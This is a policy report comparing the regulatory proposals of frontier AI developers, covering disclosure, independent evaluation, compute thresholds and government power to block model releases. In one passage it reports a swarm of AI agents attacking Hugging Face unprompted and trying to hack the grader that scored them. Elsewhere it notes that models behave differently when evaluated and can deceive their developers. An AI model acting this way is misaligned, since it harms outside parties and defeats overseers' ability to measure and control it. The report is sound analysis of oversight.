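# The policy agendas of frontier AI developers and their relation to safety

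## Who the developers are and what they ask governments for

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Several of them publish detailed proposals for what governments should do about AI. The proposals cover which models a public agency should test, whether it may stop a release, where advanced chips may go, who pays for new power lines, and what happens to people who lose their jobs. A developer's policy agenda is the set of laws, programmes and government actions it publicly asks for.

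A policy agenda is different from a safety framework, which is a developer's published rules for testing its own models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a Frontier Safety Framework. A framework binds only the company that writes it, and that company can rewrite it, whereas a law also binds competitors. Anthropic's *Policy*, a web page that lists the company's priorities, points out that only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law. That is a good reason for a cautious company to have an agenda, and an equally good one for an incautious company, since a law can hurt a rival more than it hurts the company that sponsors it.

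### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. *AI in America*, OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025, uses a similarly loose definition, the large language models that lead on capability benchmarks. A statute needs a threshold that a company can tell it has crossed. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

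Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes starting with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher, until experts write a standard based on capabilities. Google considers any threshold based only on FLOP both too broad and too narrow, and Anthropic acknowledges that training a dangerous model may come to require less compute.

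Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model materially contributes to mass death, injury or damage. Anthropic takes its wording from SB 53, a Californian law, and names four dangers that its proposed rules would cover: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, also lists chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems with little human work. Google wants a capability standard that would measure help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control.

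System cards and risk reports come up in nearly every proposal. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to report its tests, capabilities and safeguards. A risk report assesses the catastrophic risk from all of a developer's models together. Anthropic wants the law to require one at least every six months.

### OpenAI's five principles

OpenAI (2026) opens its June 2026 public policy agenda with five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman (2026), its chief executive, had explained them at more length that April in *Our principles*. He describes democratization as resisting the concentration of power in a few hands and letting democratic processes, rather than AI labs alone, settle the key decisions. Empowerment means giving users wide latitude. Universal prosperity is the hope that everyone can have an excellent life,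 which Altman ties to building enormous amounts of computing infrastructure and perhaps to new economic models. Resilience covers risks that no lab can handle alone, such as an engineered pathogen, for which society would need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. Adaptability is a promise to change positions as the company learns and to be open about the changes.

These principles are hard to turn into policy. Altman concedes that OpenAI may sometimes have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, but he offers no test for when. Democratization is also hard to apply. In its federal blueprint, OpenAI argues that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation, yet it leaves the decision to release each model with the developer. The two positions are compatible if officials gather information now and legislate later, but the principle would be equally consistent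 with letting the government block a release.

### From voluntary commitments to binding rules

The policy positions of OpenAI and Anthropic moved roughly from voluntary commitments in 2023 to disclosure laws in 2025 and binding rules in 2026. Microsoft's positions fit this sequence poorly, and Meta's do not fit it at all.

In July 2023 the White House announced a set of voluntary AI commitments, which frontier developers adopted. Microsoft had already asked for more. That May its president, Brad Smith, launched a blueprint with rules for advanced models similar to the safeguards banks use against fraud and terrorism, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Microsoft*. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares company positions, identifies the blueprint's main proposal as a new regulator that would license both the deployment of powerful models and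 the data centres that train them. When Smith (2023) testified before a Senate subcommittee in September, he called a legislative framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley "a strong and positive step". Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), published the same day, also proposes "safety brakes" for highly capable AI in critical infrastructure and a duty on developers to know who their customers are.

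The requests then got milder for a while. In June 2024, as legislators from Connecticut to California drafted bills, Google defended the US government's existing approach in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024). In January 2025, OpenAI compared AI regulation to Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person with a flag to walk ahead of every car and limited cars to four miles an hour. OpenAI instead wanted developers who volunteered to work with federal agencies on testing their models to get preemption in return, meaning that federal law would displace state laws on the same risks.

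The six recommendations Anthropic sent the White House in March 2025 focused more on security but were hardly more binding. They covered government capacity to test models, tighter export controls on chips, better security at AI labs, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, faster government adoption of AI, and preparation for economic disruption. As the company summarized them, none would have required a developer to test a model or hold one back.

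In the same period, the developers supported disclosure laws. Anthropic backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, early in 2026, SB 315 in Illinois, and OpenAI's 2026 agenda endorses all three. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives the fullest account of why the company stopped at disclosure in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the form the risks would take was unclear, so a law written ahead of time could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, whereas disclosure would produce the evidence for a better-aimed law later. He adds that such measures were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". His argument from uncertainty is respectable, and critics of regulation make it too. His second reason is weaker, because Anthropic was among the companies telling lawmakers what to do and so had some part in deciding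 what was possible.

By June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI supported mandatory testing of frontier models. Amodei attributes the change to new evidence. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software, and he expects biological risks to follow. He now wants a regulator something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing by outsiders and government power to block or reverse a release. OpenAI's stated reason has more to do with competition. It says it sees early signs of recursive self-improvement, expects these to increase the pressure on companies and countries to race, and concludes that voluntary commitments and company policies are not enough. It wants to require that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, evaluate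 the most capable models before release. OpenAI still wants federal preemption of state AI laws, which it requested in 2025 in exchange for voluntary testing and now requests as part of a mandatory scheme. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company pressed Congress in September to act within the session.

Microsoft's reasons were more commercial, and Smith was frank about them. That June the Commerce Department had used export-control law to force Anthropic to pull two models from the market, and officials had then pressed OpenAI to hold back another. Smith thought Washington was right to act on the security risk, but in an interview published in July (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*), he called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He said that businesses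 cannot plan around that and that foreign customers will not buy a service that might be withdrawn overnight. A company in this position can want a statute without being especially afraid of AI, since the alternative is regulation that officials improvise.

The tone had changed by December 8, when Smith asked Congress to pass a safety law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government halt or delay the release of a frontier model it judges too dangerous. *Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'* (Goldman, 2026) described this as the most urgent plea yet from a big technology company. The plan has five steps and cites a surge in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026). It revives the customer checks of 2023, now as a duty on cloud providers that sell frontier-scale computing power. Microsoft is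 one of those providers, so the rule would burden it too. The plan looks like a return to an old position, the licensing regime of 2023.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, takes the opposite position in an August 2026 essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*, which argues that the main danger is too much control in too few hands. He objects to any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" (quoted in Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Instead of review before release, he wants companies to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Platformer lists his other requests: quicker approval of data centres, continued export controls on chips, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The newsletter observes that each of these suits Meta's business. Meta and Anthropic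 disagree about distillation. Zuckerberg wants to protect what he calls the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), while Anthropic wants developers to report distillation attacks on their models to the government. Each position is what the company's place in the market would predict, so neither is much evidence about safety.

### The main documents

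| Date | Author and document | Chief requests |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Microsoft (Brad Smith), *Governing AI* | A new regulator to license powerful models and the data centres that train them; safety brakes for critical infrastructure; customer checks |
| January 2025 | OpenAI, Economic Blueprint | A voluntary route to federal testing in return for preemption; exports of models to allies; investment in chips, data, energy and talent |
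| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission to the White House | Government testing capacity; tighter chip export controls; lab security; 50 gigawatts of power by 2027; government use of AI; economic data |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI, federal blueprint | Mandatory CAISI evaluation with no power to block; annual outside audits; incident reports; preemption once a federal law exists |
| 3 June 2026 | OpenAI, public policy agenda | The blueprint's requests in brief, plus rules on youth safety, deepfakes, worker training and the energy costs of data centres |
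| June 2026 | Anthropic, Advanced AI Framework | Mandatory testing, disclosure and outside evaluation; some authority to block or deter unsafe models; narrow preemption, and only by a strong federal law |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Economic Policy Framework | Better measurement of AI's effect on work; support systems that can reach displaced workers quickly |
| 25 June 2026 | Google, *A Pragmatic Approach* | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight; annual procedural audits; existing law for everyday AI |
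| August 2026 | Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), *The Future Is for Everyone* | No policy that slows releases; government access during training; faster data centres; protection for distillation |
| 8 December 2026 | Microsoft (Brad Smith), five-step plan | Power to halt or delay frontier releases; exemptions for open-weight and smaller models; customer checks by cloud providers; no private AI built to break encryption |

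Few of these requests have become federal law. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs was still treating a national framework as a goal, and urged the states to pass matching laws in the meantime (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). In spring 2026 sceptics argued that Congress has a record of getting stuck on technology policy, including privacy and social media. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) warned that the executives' plans may turn out to be "pipe dreams".

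All the documents in the table come from five American companies. Pielemeier and colleagues chose the same five because they were the most vocal, which leaves out xAI, Amazon, the French developer Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and the leading Chinese companies. Their article does mention Cohere as a competitor that has pushed back against the calls for regulation. The selection is not evidence of how much the other companies publish or what they want, but it means that an apparent consensus among "the developers" may be a consensus among the handful with the largest policy departments.

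### Three questions to ask of a proposal

The agendas use the same terms, including testing, audits, standards and oversight, for very different proposals. Useful questions about each proposal are what it would do, whom it would bind, and whether it would lower catastrophic risk.

Both OpenAI and Google favour audits. Google's auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Google wants substantive audits once standards for them have been written. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would evaluate the model itself but could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead without penalty. Pielemeier and colleagues, working from OpenAI's shorter agenda, found that the company had not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. The federal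 blueprint does address this, and it would not give CAISI that power.

The proposals vary just as much in whom and what they cover. A small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would fall outside Anthropic's thresholds. Microsoft's December plan would exempt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run and no one can later recall. It is not entirely clear that Google's proposed rules would bind anyone. The private regulators its paper cites as examples to follow enforce binding rules on their members, but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as "voluntary".

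The question about risk is the hardest of the three because it requires a comparison with what would happen anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI already give CAISI access to their models before release. A law requiring this would mainly prevent them from changing their minds, and would have more effect on a developer that now refuses. Other requests have little to do with catastrophe. Fifty gigawatts of new power may be good for the economy, but its direct effect is more AI, sooner. Counting it as a safety measure requires a further argument about who would otherwise develop advanced AI first. A rule can also work as intended and still leave a serious risk uncovered. Under the capability standard that Google eventually wants, a model that was no help to hackers or weapon-makers would not count as frontier, however likely it was to escape its developer's control.

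## Disclosure and outside testing of frontier models

A disclosure law requires developers to test their models, publish the results and let outsiders check them. California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, counted three states with safety-framework laws by August 2026. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, from June 2026, would add regular risk reports and independent evaluation. Pielemeier and colleagues call Anthropic's approach to transparency the most extensive among the five companies they compared.

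### What a developer would have to publish

Under Anthropic's thresholds, the duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Anthropic wants a government agency to review these criteria at least once a year. A company that meets them would have to test its models for each of the framework's four risks, which include biological weapons and automated research.

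The company first publishes a safety framework that describes its tests and safeguards for each risk, names the corporate officer responsible, and explains how the company can change the document. Every year it certifies to the agency that it has followed the framework, and it faces civil penalties for material misrepresentation. The proposal sets no minimum for how strict the framework must be, a weakness it shares with Google's first audits.

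The next requirement is a system card, which the company must provide only when it puts a model on general release that is materially more capable than its earlier releases in any of the four areas, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The card summarises the tests, the model's behaviour, and how the release changes the company's overall risk assessment.

A model used only inside the company does not trigger a system card, however capable it is. The risk report, published at least every six months, partly fills this gap. It covers every model the company offers to customers, plus any substantially riskier model it uses internally. For each of the four risks, the company explains how harm could occur, what its models can do, and how much risk remains after its safeguards. A powerful internal model could still run for months before it appeared in any public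 document, and Anthropic concedes that faster progress may call for more frequent reports. Amodei's later proposal for legislation, from November 2026, goes further. He wants a risk assessment every time a frontier model starts training or goes into internal use, according to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*.

The company would also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the agency. Four kinds of event would qualify: theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights (its trained parameters); actual harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it would not count. Public-records laws would not apply to these reports.

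A real case suggests that Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Nobody had asked them to, and the attacks had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell under the clause on deception, which it arguably did. Yet a regulator would want to know about such an event, since Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Anthropic wrote its definition before the details came out. OpenAI's request to Congress in September has a simpler trigger, calling for prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents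 security controls.

The framework also has security provisions, because disclosure does little good if someone steals the model. Anthropic would require developers to have a programme that protects model weights, training systems and internal development against outsiders and insiders. Developers would publish a general description of the programme and give the agency details on request. They would also regularly hire or assign people to attack their defences, tell the agency what kinds of weakness those people found, and report distillation attacks.

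The security rules rightly extend to outside evaluators, since a model could be stolen from any evaluator with deep access to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### How evaluators would stay independent

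Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Such access is feasible. METR got much the same in 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

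The evaluator then publishes a review, judging whether the company's report contains enough information, its reasoning is rigorous and its redactions are appropriate, and stating any disagreement about the level of risk. The evaluator must keep trade secrets and national-security matters confidential, but can otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review.

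Anthropic defines an evaluator as independent if it has no financial interest in the developer. Its individual reviewers must also have no major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would certify this, and might have to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. Anthropic also suggests cooling-off periods before an evaluator's staff can join a developer, and a fund financed by the whole industry so that no evaluator depends on one company's fees.

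A harder problem is that developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random when the stakes are high. Random assignment would do most to stop the shopping, because it takes the choice away from the company. But Anthropic says only that agencies "could" do this, and it works only if there are several good evaluators. The ratings would also depend on developers' cooperation, because an evaluator can show rigorous reasoning in public only if the developer lets it publish the evidence.

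Anthropic says that ideally a government agency would be able to do all this itself, and that it might eventually replace private evaluators.

### What the other developers ask for

In its June agenda, OpenAI proposes that CAISI, the federal testing body, evaluate models, create a system of independent assessors and prioritize monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI's requirements for state laws are a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits.

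The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) annotated OpenAI's federal blueprint and found that its effectiveness depends on CAISI's capacity, since the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release to meet its deadlines. The institute also questioned the plan to build a private assessment industry from scratch. It argued that the government might do the job faster and more independently because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. This is a good point about independence from the companies, but it doesn't address independence from politicians. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified.

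In September OpenAI asked Congress for further measures. According to Stanciuc, these include common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity requirements, clear rules for reporting incidents, compulsory monitoring for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended), and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". A true gate would block the release of a model that fails the evaluation, but OpenAI's June blueprint had left the release decision with the developer. The word "gates" may mark a change of position, or it may mean only that the developer has to run the evaluation.

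The other three companies ask for less outside scrutiny or tie it to licensing. Google would have established audit firms carry out its annual procedural audits. It would also have developers certify their own models to a new industry-funded body before releasing a significantly more capable model. Meta's main policy statement omits external audits and has little on transparency reports, but Meta is the only one of the five companies to call explicitly for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint made outside testing part of a licensing scheme and added annual transparency reports and advance notice of large training runs. Anthropic's June framework does not include advance notice, although giving it takes little effort and the government would learn about a model before anyone can use it.

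### Which models a compute threshold would catch

These duties bind only the companies and models that the law covers, so a tenfold difference in the compute threshold matters a great deal. A common approximation of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, while a model with 300 billion parameters would reach Google's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ after about 56 trillion.

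In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only to individual models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would therefore exclude most of a leading developer's models from that year. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover those trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, but Anthropic has not published how many there were.

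Among older models with published figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds and DeepSeek's V3 falls below both. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that V3, released the same year, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

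The gap narrows if the law covers companies rather than single models, as Anthropic's framework does. Under that framework, a developer with one large model is covered, and its risk report must include its smaller models too. A company test at 10²⁶ would probably have covered Anthropic in 2026, since "most" implies that at least one Claude model exceeded that threshold. It would miss an equally capable rival that never used that much compute.

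Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Early in the third year, it would fall below Anthropic's threshold as well.

The financial conditions leave another gap. A developer with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt from Anthropic's proposed rules, however large its model. These conditions usefully spare universities and small companies a lot of paperwork, but a smaller firm's model can be just as dangerous.

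A threshold based on capabilities would deal with much of this. It would cover a model that could help build a biological weapon even if the model had cost little to train, and it might exempt a huge but harmless one. OpenAI's September request is capability-based, Google wants such a standard eventually, and Anthropic accepts that one may become necessary.

If a testing law applies only to models with certain capabilities, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. A developer knows its compute budget before training begins but learns what the model can do only during or after training, so a rule based on capability alone would come too late for any duty that starts with the training run. Test results can also mislead. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the group's earlier work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when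 they are aware of being evaluated. A sensible law would probably use both a low compute threshold that requires a company to run some inexpensive tests and a capability threshold that determines which models must meet the full requirements.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, which is more intrusive than a review every six months. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. The proposal is modelled on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for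 legislation.

The argument for embedding evaluators inside AI developers is that visiting evaluators can ask only about what they know exists. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it, and talk to employees directly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that employees "tell you what you're missing".

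Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI in September as well. The arrangements that followed vary a great deal.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | Four months; METR-style redactions; remarks by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
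| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | First phase covers one run, within agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

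OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's four arrangements on 16 November. They fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the evaluators, described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment.

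For catastrophic risk, the most important limit is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The public knows least about these models, and a developer may be using them to build their successors. Other terms soften this limit somewhat. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, and Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which can be quite informative.

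Anthropic's arrangement is more generous. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR evaluators had moved into the company, and that it could not veto publication of their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster.

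The reason is plausible, and a company worried about a race ought to care about it, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. The result fits poorly with Anthropic's own framework, which asks that outsiders be able to reach much the same view of a developer's risk from public information as they would if they knew everything the developer knows. That standard applies to a company's own risk reports, not to METR's assessment, but the same problem arises here because readers can't see what was redacted and have to trust METR. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

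Even so, the assessment gave the public new information about how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its own models, which a test of a finished product would not have revealed. NPR reported that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to recursive self-improvement and prompted calls for new regulation.

### Who can do the work, and who pays

METR appears twice in the table because there are few organisations like it. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Funding is growing faster than the supply of evaluators. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A month later, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced that each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

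Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under the criteria Anthropic published in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet these criteria, because a large consulting firm can survive the loss of one client. But it still has a reason to keep the client, and it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce creates less of a financial conflict, because Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and OpenAI covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

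Outside testers can be dependent on developers in ways that don't involve money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

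The point about authority is the strongest, and it weakens the comparison with banking. Bank supervisors answer to a regulator and cannot be dismissed by the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei's proposal to require embedded evaluators by law would largely fix this, and a common fund would fix the problem of fees. The social ties would be harder to remove, because the people qualified to evaluate frontier models mostly come from the same small field. Longer cooling-off periods would weaken those ties but also keep some of these few people out of the work.

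## Power to block or reverse a model's release

Blocking authority is a government's legal power to prevent, restrict or reverse a model's release. Without it, a developer can release a model even after an outside evaluator warns that it is dangerous. By December 2026, Anthropic and Microsoft both wanted Congress to create some version of this power. OpenAI wanted mandatory tests but would have left the release decision to the developer, and Meta opposed any review that delayed a release. The federal government had already forced two models off the market without waiting for a statute.

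### Anthropic's options

In his June essay, Amodei models the power to block a release on aviation regulation. The power would cover only the four risks Anthropic identifies and would include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He adds that future systems may be more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon than like aeroplanes, and that he would accept tougher rules if so.

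The Federal Aviation Administration has two relevant powers, and his comparison doesn't make clear which one he means. The agency certifies a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it, so the manufacturer has to prove that the design is safe. It can also ground a type that is already flying, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, but it needs a reason to do so.

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic published the same month, is closer to the power to ground. It offers lawmakers a menu and does not recommend one design. A government agency would read the system cards, risk reports and outside evaluations and look for any of four violations:

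1. The developer has not completed or published a required document or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Evaluators would review a company periodically rather than before each release, so a dangerous new model could reach customers before any restrictions applied.

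Anthropic suggests several checks on the agency. The agency would have to sue for a remedy rather than impose one itself. In an emergency, the law could let a restriction take effect immediately and expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its remedies through fast judicial review.

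The limit on the agency's discretion is the most questionable of these checks. If government scientists found a serious danger that the developer's evaluator did not, the agency could challenge the evaluator's qualifications or access, but it could not act on its own scientists' finding. The rule also gives developers a reason to understate risk in their own reports, since a candid assessment could become grounds for a ban. But an official who can block a model on personal judgement can also use that power against a company the administration dislikes, a risk Anthropic had reason to take seriously within days.

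### What the government did in 2026

In April, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too powerful for general release. Katherine Forrest, a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss, described the decision as a wake-up call for many in government. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* observed that the industry was back in a system much like the one under President Biden.

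An executive order on advanced AI followed on 1 June, the day before OpenAI published its federal blueprint. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Amodei welcomed the order as a step towards a larger government role and asked the government to go further.

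He published that essay on 11 June, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The next day the Commerce Department ordered his company, Anthropic, to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted in *What's Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

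Export controls are a poor tool for blocking or reversing a model's release. They keep technology from foreigners, but Americans can misuse a model just as badly. The directive worked as a complete block only because Anthropic could not be sure of complying while it kept serving Americans. A developer that had checked its customers' nationality might have been able to continue serving them.

The Commerce Department restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, but the administration kept its framework secret, so nobody outside the process could read the conditions for a licence.

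Anthropic complied and argued that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent process. OpenAI also complied, accepting more government control than its own blueprint proposes. Microsoft's Brad Smith supported action on the security risk but objected to the lack of rules. According to a report that Techdirt quotes, executives at Google, Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions.

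Commentators disagreed about how much sympathy Anthropic deserved. *Leviathan Waking* compares the company to a drugmaker that has long demanded stricter drug regulation and then skips a review because the government called it voluntary. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, was more troubled by how little the government had made public, and thought, as Anthropic did, that the episode strengthened the case for a statute.

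### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*).

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. "Imminent" means that this risk is present or impending. The definition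 does not seem to require that an attack be under way, which makes it broader than the word suggests.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent to allow them. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order and hand over the information behind it.

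A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can continue only if the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The Secretary must lift an order once its conditions are met or the danger has passed. An order can also be narrow, for example blocking only one group of customers or one kind of use. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison.

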